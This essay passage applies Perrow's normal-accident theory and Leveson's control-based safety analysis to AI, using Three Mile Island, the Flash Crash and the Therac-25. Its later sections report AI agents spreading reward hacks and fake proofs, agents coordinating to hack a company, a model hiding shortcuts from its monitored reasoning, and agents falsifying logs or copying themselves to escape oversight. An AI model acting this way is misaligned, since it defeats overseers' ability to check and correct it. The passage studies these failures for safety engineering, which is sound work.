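On March 28, 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the second loop. The leak probably caused a false signal that stopped the loop's pumps. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a set of course notes on *Normal Accidents*, retells Perrow's account of what followed. Emergency pumps started, but workers had closed the valves in front of the pumps during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long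 after a shutdown. As pressure rose in the first loop, a relief valve opened to release some of it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. Cooling water then escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself.

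The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the fuel. They could see the water level in a tank called the pressurizer, which also holds a cushion of steam that absorbs shocks in the pipes. The level was rising, which suggested too much water, while the pressure in the reactor was falling, which suggested too little. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam a shock might break a pipe. So when the emergency system began pumping cold water into the reactor, they reduced the flow. The reactor was actually short of water, and more than half of its core melted.

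Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argues that cutting back the emergency cooling water was an error only in hindsight. Operators at a plant in Ohio had done the same in 1977, and some experts at the company that built both reactors shared their fear of a full pressurizer. So many alarms were sounding at Three Mile Island that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. They dismissed a sudden jump in pressure as a faulty reading, which was reasonable because other instruments really were faulty. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed. Perrow wrote that the whole core could have melted otherwise.

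An engineer at the manufacturer had investigated the Ohio accident and recommended in a memo that every plant be warned not to cut back the water too early. The memo was still circulating within the company more than a year later, when the Three Mile Island operators cut back the water too early. Perrow doubted that the warning would have helped, because the operators would have had to know what kind of accident they were in to apply it. The manufacturer sent out new instructions afterward, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant, and the final version was closer to the old instructions.

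### Complexity and coupling

Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash was where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and from there into the engine room, where it evaporated in the heat and exploded. The tank affected the engines because they were close together, though no designer had connected them.

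Tight coupling means a lack of slack, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. The process can't be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those designers provided in advance. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other reactor designs.

A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow arranged systems in a grid.

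| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A dam: people can understand a crack but can't isolate it | A nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread in minutes |
| Loose coupling | An assembly line: a stopped machine is easy to see, and the rest of the work can wait | A university: surprises are common, but another teacher can take the class |

Complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, in which several failures interact. He called them normal because the system's structure makes them unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. His examples of such systems include chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and military early-warning systems.

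Designers can't examine every interaction in advance because there are too many possible combinations of parts. (The calculations here are illustrations and do not come from Perrow.) Ten parts make 45 pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950. Four failures combined at Three Mile Island, and 100 parts make about 3.9 million groups of four. Most of these groups will never matter, since nearly all interactions are simple and planned even in the most complex systems. Piccard's notes suggest that perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in an accident-prone system, compared with 99% in a safer one. Among 4,950 pairs, that would mean about 500 complex interactions instead of about 50. However, the number of parts does not determine whether a system is complex in Perrow's sense. He counted universities as complex and the manufacture of fighter aircraft as linear.

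### Why safeguards can add failures

Engineers usually protect a system by adding backups and alarms. Each is another part that can fail, and it may connect parts that were previously separate. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. Coolant tore it loose and carried it to where it blocked the flow, and part of the fuel melted.

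Backups also help less than they seem to if one cause can disable several at once. Suppose two pumps each fail in one emergency in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails in one emergency in 1,000, the plant will lose both about 11 times as often.

Perrow gives an example of a safety check that caused a false alarm of a missile attack. Equipment at NORAD, the North American air defense command, continually sent messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a warning of a real attack, but gave the number of missiles as zero. When a 46-cent computer chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers established in less than three minutes that the alarm was false, because the satellites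 and radar, which worked differently from the line check, had detected no missiles.

Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need two incompatible kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, with operators who promptly follow instructions, because trouble can spread within seconds and only someone with a view of the whole plant can know what a local change will do elsewhere. But complex interactions create situations that the instructions don't cover. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators followed their training in a situation it hadn't prepared them for. The people closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand such situations, so they need the freedom to ignore the instructions. Perrow could find no way for an organization to have both kinds of control.

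### What to abandon, and what the book says about computers

If neither better operators nor more safeguards can prevent normal accidents, people have to decide which systems to live with. Perrow compared the harm a technology might do with the cost of replacing it. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought they could be catastrophic and had cheap alternatives. He would have restricted genetic engineering and some shipping, and tolerated but improved chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. He closed the 1999 edition by writing that elites had constructed the dangerous systems, and that these systems "can be changed or abandoned".

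This ranking had no separate category for computers. In the 1984 book they appear mainly as parts of other systems, such as the slow printer at Three Mile Island. For the 1999 edition, Perrow added a postscript on the Y2K problem, the worry that programs that stored years as two digits would fail when 2000 began. According to his publisher's description, he considered this the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Some systems did fail when the date changed, but the failures stayed isolated. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, but also admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He suggested that his theory suits a single hard-wired system better than a network of loosely connected systems, in which people can often work around a failure.

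### The Flash Crash and claims 3 and 4

Sotala and Yampolskiy used the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 to show that machines can act too fast for their supervisors. The crash also illustrates claim 4, that small faults combine and spread. According to the official US report, a mutual-fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

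The market that afternoon was both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The fund's program treated volume as a sign that other people wanted to trade, and its designers had apparently not expected the program's own sales to inflate that volume. The price then fell within minutes, too fast for most people to work out why. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and then the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes.

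Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted machines that choose well, whereas Perrow's theory suggests adding slack to the system. The five-second trading pause added slack, which gave buyers time to return. It did not improve any program's decisions or require human judgment. Exchanges can use such pauses because stopping trading is not physically dangerous. A pause would have done less at Three Mile Island, where the fuel was still producing heat.

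Perrow's 1984 book anticipated claim 4 for systems the size of a power plant. He described the same causes and concluded that some accidents will get past any set of safeguards. His argument does not easily extend to the whole world, as he recognized after Y2K. The loss of control in his main case was also temporary, since the operators eventually stopped the leak.

Perrow came less close to making claim 3, about machines that even patient experts can't predict. The operators at Three Mile Island were baffled for hours, but investigators later reconstructed the accident almost second by second because they understood each part. Perrow wrote that in many chemical processes people know what works without knowing why, which is closer to the problem with trained AI systems. But he treated this as one source of complexity among several, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

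### Applying the theory to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. AI systems are opaque, and those that trade shares or defend computer networks act faster than a reactor. Their owners also have goals other than safety, and competition encourages them to release systems early. In an extreme case, the military systems of two countries might react to each other so quickly that they start a "flash war". Maas added that operators may not know what a near-accident looks like in an AI system, so they may get few useful warnings.

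Maas thought some uses of AI were less dangerous than this. A program that advises judges on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts work slowly enough for someone to notice and correct its errors. For faster systems, he recommended reducing the opacity or the coupling, limiting speed and autonomy outside the intended setting, and using a variety of AI designs so that one flaw does not affect them all. He called these proposals largely speculative. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) drew on his analysis to suggest limits on AI's role in important social functions.

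Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI differently on Perrow's grid, as complex but not yet tightly coupled. Few systems connected one model to another, though they expected that to change. They also added two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability. Almost anyone can run an AI model, whereas few organizations can build a reactor, so the places where something could go wrong are spread around the world. The second is incompleteness, meaning that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in a new setting.

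Bianchi and colleagues cited the language model GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as evidence of complexity. But that figure measures size, which Perrow did not equate with complexity. Their stronger evidence is a change in translation programs. Older programs translated in several steps, and engineers could check the result of each one. A newer program uses a single network, with no intermediate step where a check could catch an error before it affects the rest of the process.

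Bianchi and colleagues also discussed connecting a language model to a self-driving car, and proposed a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation. This would loosen the coupling by slowing the system down. But the experiments on complacency suggest that drivers would soon confirm almost anything, and the screen would then add a delay without providing much of a check. Bianchi and colleagues ruled out Perrow's most drastic remedy, abandoning the technology, because they thought future economic development already depended on AI.

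Developers now connect AI models to one another far more often than in 2023. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson described three incidents involving groups of AI agents, including one in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. He concluded that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, much as Perrow had argued about components such as valves and pumps.

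### Cheating among AI agents as a test of coupling

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily one fault, reward hacking, passes from one AI agent to another. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing grade. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Many agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work.

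Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record cheated too. The weakness was in how the agents were connected, since the record still showed all of them how to cheat. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread.

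The way the cheating began resembles one of Perrow's small combinations. When the shared record was empty and the instructions left out how the system accepted work, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When Vaid gave other agents one more sentence, which truthfully stated that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A faulty test and an accurate sentence about grading are both ordinary in a software project.

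Vaid then arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and made one agent cheat in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after the same number of rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

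Other results show that the coupling depended on the problem and the model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the fault did not spread even though the connection was the same. This supports Maas's advice to use a variety of designs, because identical agents share the same weaknesses. It also means that a diagram of which agents can communicate would not show how tightly coupled they are.

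These experiments support the second half of claim 4, that faults spread, better than the first half, that different faults combine. Nearly all the spread was agents copying one kind of cheat, which anyone who read the code could have recognized. Vaid counted rounds and did not measure whether people would have had time to step in. A Google DeepMind case study suggests that they might not. According to tbreak, a technology news site, 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Some agents audited the fakes and complained without prompting from people, but as Vaid noted, they lacked the tools to stop the spread.

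### Objections and replies

Perrow offered no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. Maas called many AI systems tightly coupled in 2018, while Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet tightly coupled. They may have had different systems in mind, but the theory provides no way to settle a real disagreement. Applying it also risks circular reasoning, because after any bad accident an investigator can find an interaction that nobody expected and call the system complex. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore asks anyone who applies the theory to an AI deployment to explain which interactions are relevant.

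Perrow replied by citing a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and whose results supported the theory. So these properties can be measured, though measuring them in AI would probably require tests like Vaid's. The theory also led to a wrong prediction about Y2K, which would have been impossible if it were purely circular.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed the good records to constant training, learning from experience, and a commitment to safety at every level. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied this idea to AI and argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organization.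 Bianchi and colleagues' point about availability makes that hard, because nobody can train everyone who downloads a model the way a navy trains its carrier crews.

A good record is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. A system with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 60% chance of running for 50 years without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and found Perrow's more convincing. In the organizations that handled the weapons, rivalry between groups and pressure to keep operating often prevented people from learning from mistakes. But Perrow accepted that air traffic control had become safer as its managers separated the routes and so loosened the coupling, a kind of improvement that fits both theories.

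In *Beyond Normal Accidents*, Leveson and her colleagues called Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic, and in 2009 they argued that both he and the high-reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety. The accidents Perrow describes begin when parts fail, and the high-reliability researchers try to make people and equipment perform consistently. But accidents can also happen when the parts work as designed, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Leveson's method starts from the dangerous states a system could reach. Engineers don't have to predict every route to such a state if they can design the system to prevent or escape it.

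One safeguard at Three Mile Island might have been a gauge for the water level in the core, which would have exposed the danger whatever its cause. Perrow reported that an official of the manufacturer was reluctant to recommend one because it would create other problems. Those problems are a reason to design the gauge carefully, but they don't show that the accident was unavoidable.

Some accidents that look like Perrow's normal accidents may also have simpler causes. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traced several military accidents involving software to known faults that the armed forces could have fixed. Three Mile Island partly fits this description, since the type of relief valve that failed there had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. Perrow answered that warnings are easy to pick out only after an accident. American nuclear plants were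 sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety problems a year, and nobody had a good system for analyzing them.

Perrow wrote that normal accidents are far less common than ordinary, preventable failures of parts. Bianchi and colleagues described the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as unfolding much as he had outlined, but in *Accidents, Normal* he classed Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as avoidable accidents, in which designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes.

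## Leveson on software that meets its specification and still causes harm

Unlike Perrow, Leveson was especially interested in accidents in which no part fails. Her best-known case, the Therac-25 radiation machine, did have faulty software, but she argued that fixing its faults one at a time was the wrong response.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with electrons or X-rays. Clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses of radiation from them. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

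To produce X-rays, the machine fires electrons at a target, with a beam current about 100 times that used for electron treatment. A filter spreads the X-rays and absorbs much of their energy. A turntable moves the target and filter into the beam's path. If the turntable is in the wrong position when the beam is at X-ray strength, the patient receives a dangerous dose.

The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from starting unless everything is in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One person had written the software over several years, apparently with very little documentation.

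On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She was experienced and typed fast, so she corrected the mistake within seconds. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the change, while another part moved the turntable to the electron position. The program apparently did not check that the two settings matched. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment.

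The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He was already getting up to find help when she pressed the key, but she couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

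Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it at first because he typed too slowly.

A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. An operator happened to press the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero.

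AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, though its engineers could not make it fail. It modified the machines and announced that they were at least 100,000 times safer.

This figure made later accidents harder to recognize. When a patient at Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. They did not suspect an overdose, partly because AECL had told them that safety had improved enormously. AECL also wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

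Leveson and Turner wrote that the software "lied" to the operators. The concentrated beam had overloaded the radiation sensors, which then gave a low reading, and the program displayed it. This is closer to Bainbridge's camouflaged fault than to claim 6, so the word "lied" is not an early warning about deceptive machines.

The accidents also fall short of loss of control. People could have switched the machines off at any time in the 20 months before February 1987, but most didn't know there was a reason to. That month the US and Canadian authorities told AECL to advise clinics to stop routine use of the machines, and AECL later added hardware safeguards.

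### Why reliable software can be unsafe

Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware* (1995), described the Therac-25's software as highly reliable. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL assumed it was therefore safe.

But safety depends on the whole system, so the reliability of the software alone doesn't show whether a machine is safe. The Therac-20's software had the same editing fault that killed two people in Texas. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and circuit breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made all kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which sometimes triggered the fault. The protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

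Leveson and Turner concluded that complex software will always contain another error, so engineers have to make the whole system safe despite such errors. Leveson had argued this in a 1986 survey, *Software Safety*, where she also distinguished between preventing failures and preventing accidents. One practical lesson was to keep the hardware interlocks when adding a computer. The lesson has been slow to spread. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson observed that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

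Leveson and Turner wrote that the Therac-25 was also unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, the statement of what the software is supposed to do. Typically the requirements leave something out, such as a condition that can arise in the plant. Programmers may then write exactly what the requirements call for and still produce dangerous software.

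Leveson's standard example, described in her 2004 lecture notes, *Software System Safety*, is a chemical reactor accident in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all its settings as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the water at a low rate, as the requirements specified. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

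Leaving everything alone is a sensible rule when a plant is in a steady state, but not when it is in the middle of a change. Testing the program against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the program met the specification. In the lecture notes, Leveson attributed such accidents to what Perrow called interactive complexity and tight coupling, although she thought his conclusions were too pessimistic.

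Leveson bases her claim about requirements on her reading of accident investigations, and coding errors are not always distinct from missing requirements. The missing check on the Therac-25's turntable could count as either. But the reactor case alone shows that software can cause an accident while meeting its specification.

### Accidents as failures of control

The distinction between reliability and safety was in print by 1986. Leveson published the accident model she built on it in a 2004 paper, and then at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The earliest AI-risk surveys could have used the distinction but not the model.

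Leveson's model defines a safe system as one that stays within certain constraints. It explains an accident by the constraint that nothing enforced, whereas investigators usually explain it as a chain of events and look for the one that went wrong. For the Therac-25, one constraint would be that the beam must never fire at X-ray strength unless the target and filter are in place. Hardware, software, a person or a regulation could enforce it.

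Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends a command to an actuator, such as a motor or valve, which changes the process. Sensors measure the result and send feedback to the controller, which uses it to choose the next command. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works.

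Leveson called this last item the process model. In a person it is a mental picture, and in a program it may be a few stored values. Many accidents occur because the process model doesn't match the process, so the controller acts appropriately for a situation that no longer exists or never did. The operator in Tyler, for example, believed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units, and continuing the treatment would have been right for a patient in that condition.

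A control action can be unsafe in four ways. An insulin pump, for example, may give insulin when the patient's blood sugar is already low, or fail to give any when it is high. It may also give the right dose too early or too late, or continue for too long or stop too soon. The pump can do any of these without being broken. An engineer can check each command for all four before anyone builds the machine.

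Control loops also exist above the machine. Hospital managers supervise operators, a manufacturer supervises its products, and a regulator supervises the manufacturer, and each needs feedback to do so. In the Therac-25 case, AECL told hospitals that there had been no other accidents, so each hospital assumed its own was isolated. AECL's process model was also wrong. The company had concluded that an overdose was impossible, and it discounted the reports that should have changed its mind.

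### An AI coding agent and its approver

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with the harm and works backward. In an invented example, a company uses an AI coding agent to maintain its customer database. The agent proposes commands, and an employee must approve each one before it runs.

The analyst first names a loss that the company wants to avoid, such as permanently losing customers' records. The analyst then identifies the hazard, which Leveson defined as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the database can delete live records when there is no working backup. Defining the hazard this way directs attention to something the company can control. The company can't guarantee that nobody will ever issue a bad command, but it can keep the database out of that state.

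The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could produce the hazard or make the loss worse. For the employee's action, approving a command, the four possibilities look like this:

| How the action can be unsafe | The employee's approval |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | Approves deleting records that have no backup |
| Not given when needed | Does not approve a repair while a fault is destroying records |
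| Given at the wrong time | Approves a deletion before the nightly backup has finished |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | Approves all commands for one task, and the approval still applies during the next |

The analyst then has to explain how a sensible employee could do one of these things. Suppose the company has told the agent to remove tables that its software no longer uses. The agent finds one that no program has read for eleven months and proposes to delete it. It summarizes the change as "remove unused table", and all the tests pass. The employee approves, not knowing that the accountants need the table once a year for the tax return. The agent did what the company asked. The employee took "unused" to mean "unneeded", and nothing in the summary or the tests corrected this.

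The experiments on complacency give little reason to expect that telling employees to be more careful would help much. Leveson's method leads instead to a new constraint: the database must refuse to delete live records unless a separate program has successfully restored a backup of them that day, and the company must keep that backup for at least two years. The database enforces this however persuasive the agent's summary is. The analyst might also improve the feedback by having the approval screen show, directly from the database, how many records a command would delete and when somebody last opened them.

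The analysis then starts again with the new parts included. If the backup program breaks down, the database might block an urgent repair, which is the danger in the table's second row. If the agent has permission to change the database's access rules, it could remove the new constraint, so the company also has to revoke that permission.

A reliability calculation would miss most of this. If the agent issues 200 commands a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and the employee catches 95% of the errors, one error will get through about every 100 days. But the deletion of the tax table would count as a success in this calculation, because the agent carried out its instruction correctly.

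### Whether a wrong requirement is a wrong goal

Claim 5 is that a machine can do harm by following a wrong instruction. The reactor accident fits this claim exactly, because a flawless program would have caused it too. By 1993 Leveson had described this mechanism in print and concluded that more reliable software would not be enough to prevent such accidents. Readers could have learned this from her work at the time, so she anticipated claim 5 for individual machines. Wiener had raised the same worry in 1960, but Leveson documented real accidents and later offered a procedure for finding a wrong instruction before it does harm.

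The reactor's program followed a fixed rule and did not look for other ways to satisfy its requirements. It reached the gap in them only because the oil signal happened to arrive just after the catalyst. AI-risk writers worry about similar gaps in instructions, but a modern AI agent may have a goal and work out for itself how to achieve it. It can then find gaps that chance would rarely have exposed.

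Suppose, to simplify, that an instruction permits 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. A program that follows a fixed rule takes the harmful action only when circumstances lead to it, perhaps one time in 10,000. A system that scores all the actions and picks the best will take the harmful one every time if it scores highest. Harmful shortcuts often do score well, because they avoid the difficult part of the job. For example, removing a patient from a hospital's waiting list takes a few seconds, while treating the patient may take hours.

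A record of safe operation therefore provides less reassurance about a system that searches for solutions than about a fixed program. Years of safe operation are at least weak evidence that a fixed program's requirements have no serious gap in the conditions it usually meets. But a more capable version of a system that searches may find a gap that the old version missed, even if nobody has changed the instructions. The software in the accidents Leveson describes from the 1980s and 1990s did not search for unforeseen ways to meet its requirements.

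Dobbe makes a related criticism of machine learning. Training usually combines many dangerous situations into a single score without specifying any of them, so a better score makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. He adds that building constraints into a model through training is notoriously hard, and he wants safeguards outside the model that still work when it fails.

Leveson's constraints are useful here because they forbid a state regardless of how the system reaches it. The database in the example would block the deletion of any records that had no backup, whether the agent had made a simple mistake or found an ingenious shortcut. If the company only added "do not delete anything important" to the agent's instructions, that would be another requirement, and the agent might follow the wording without doing what the company intended.

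### A penalty that damaged the feedback

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to check whether a model solved a problem properly or took a shortcut. In Leveson's terms, the developer is the controller, the model in training is the process, and the written reasoning is part of the feedback.

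*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

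| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty reduced talk of shortcuts in the reasoning, but the solutions still used them. A developer who had searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

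Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it is only one comparison. The feedback was damaged but still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of training.

The Therac-25's sensors also gave a falsely reassuring reading, but they had a fixed physical limit, and engineers could install better ones. In Google's case, the developers' correction made the feedback worse. This can happen without the model wanting to hide anything, because if training penalizes answers whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, it will favor answers whose reasoning doesn't, including those that take the shortcut without mentioning it.

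Leveson's method would treat this as a missing constraint, namely that no reward or penalty may depend on the model's written reasoning. Google gave the case as an example of why it follows this rule. An analyst might have found the constraint in advance by asking whether each control action could alter the feedback as well as the process. But the constraint protects only against this kind of damage. A model might leave a shortcut out of its reasoning for other reasons, as this one did with about one in nine shortcuts before the penalty had much effect.

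### Applying the method to AI

In his chapter, Dobbe draws seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book and argues that AI developers and policymakers have yet to absorb most of them. He mainly objects that AI safety work has concentrated on the model and its training, whereas safety also depends on the people and institutions around the model. He later made a similar criticism in his 2025 response to the *International AI Safety Report*.

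In some accidents, a human supervisor fails to step in. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most journalists focused on the driver. US investigators also named her as the probable cause, but they listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Leveson sees an operator's error as a product of the environment in which it occurs. On this view, replacing the driver would have left much of the danger in place.

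In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A system that scored people's risk of fraud played a part. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that nobody had included the effects of a false accusation in the model of what the system was controlling. If they had, they could have written a constraint, such as giving families the right to challenge the decision before repaying any money.

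Another lesson is that systems tend to drift toward greater risk. Under pressure to save money, people gradually weaken the safeguards, and nothing bad happens for a while. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose work Leveson built on, thought this drift was predictable enough to manage. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations, and reporting systems that people can use without fear of punishment. This lesson adds to claim 1 by explaining why an organization that starts with good human oversight may not keep it.

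Dobbe's examples concern unfair, careless or badly supervised systems, not AI that works against its supervisors. A 2026 forum essay that takes its title from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* applies her diagrams directly to AI loss of control. Its writer had used one of the diagrams as a starting point for risk modeling at the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

The essay describes a chain of controllers above an AI agent: the user, the monitoring system, the company's leaders, and society, which includes regulators and courts. Each has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide and act, and an analyst can ask how each ability might fail. An agent could damage the company's sensing by falsifying its logs or copying itself to computers the company doesn't monitor. Lobbyists could distort a regulator's decisions. Members of the public might see a danger clearly but have too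 little economic or political power left to act.

In Leveson's diagrams, commands pass down the chain and feedback passes up. The essay adds that a capable AI can act on any level of the chain, for instance by influencing voters or sabotaging the research meant to make it safe. Engineers would then have to defend the control system against attack as well as accidents. On this view, loss of control usually begins with a breach at one level that makes the next breach easier. If AI takes over much of a company's research, for example, fewer employees remain who might notice or report a problem.

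The essay gives no evidence that the method reveals dangers AI-risk writers had missed, and they already knew several of its examples. The method is useful because it states the dangers in a common form. An engineer can work on a problem such as "the company can't tell whether its logs are genuine", while "people lose control of AI" is hard to investigate.

Both applications face the objection that hazard analysis needs a system whose parts and limits are known. Designers can list every command an insulin pump will ever give, but they can't do this for an AI agent that can write programs and use the internet, since it can create new tools for itself. The agent's process model may also be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read, so an analyst can't easily check it for mistakes. Dobbe accepts much of this objection. He writes that AI systems are so flexible that it would be naive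 to expect the methods to apply straightforwardly.

One reply is that the analysis starts from the hazards, so it doesn't need a complete list of what the agent might do. In the coding example, the analyst had to understand the database and its access rules, but not how the agent works internally. This approach works as long as the agent can't get around the rules, which becomes harder to guarantee as agents get better at finding flaws in software.

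Dobbe replies that the method can help people decide whether to use AI for a job at all. If nobody can state the constraints or say what would enforce them, that is a reason to choose a simpler system or a narrower task. For instance, the company with the customer database could let the agent work only on a copy and use an ordinary program with a short list of permitted commands to transfer the results.

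## Machines that pursue goals and resist correction

In the database example, an agent with permission to change the access rules could remove the company's new constraint. An engineer using Leveson's method would revoke that permission without needing to know why an agent might remove the constraint. AI-risk writers have offered a reason. They argue that a capable machine seeks resources, avoids shutdown and deceives its overseers because these help with almost any goal (claim 6). If anything in the AI-risk argument was new, it was probably this claim and claim 7, about permanent worldwide loss.

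### A robot that only plays chess

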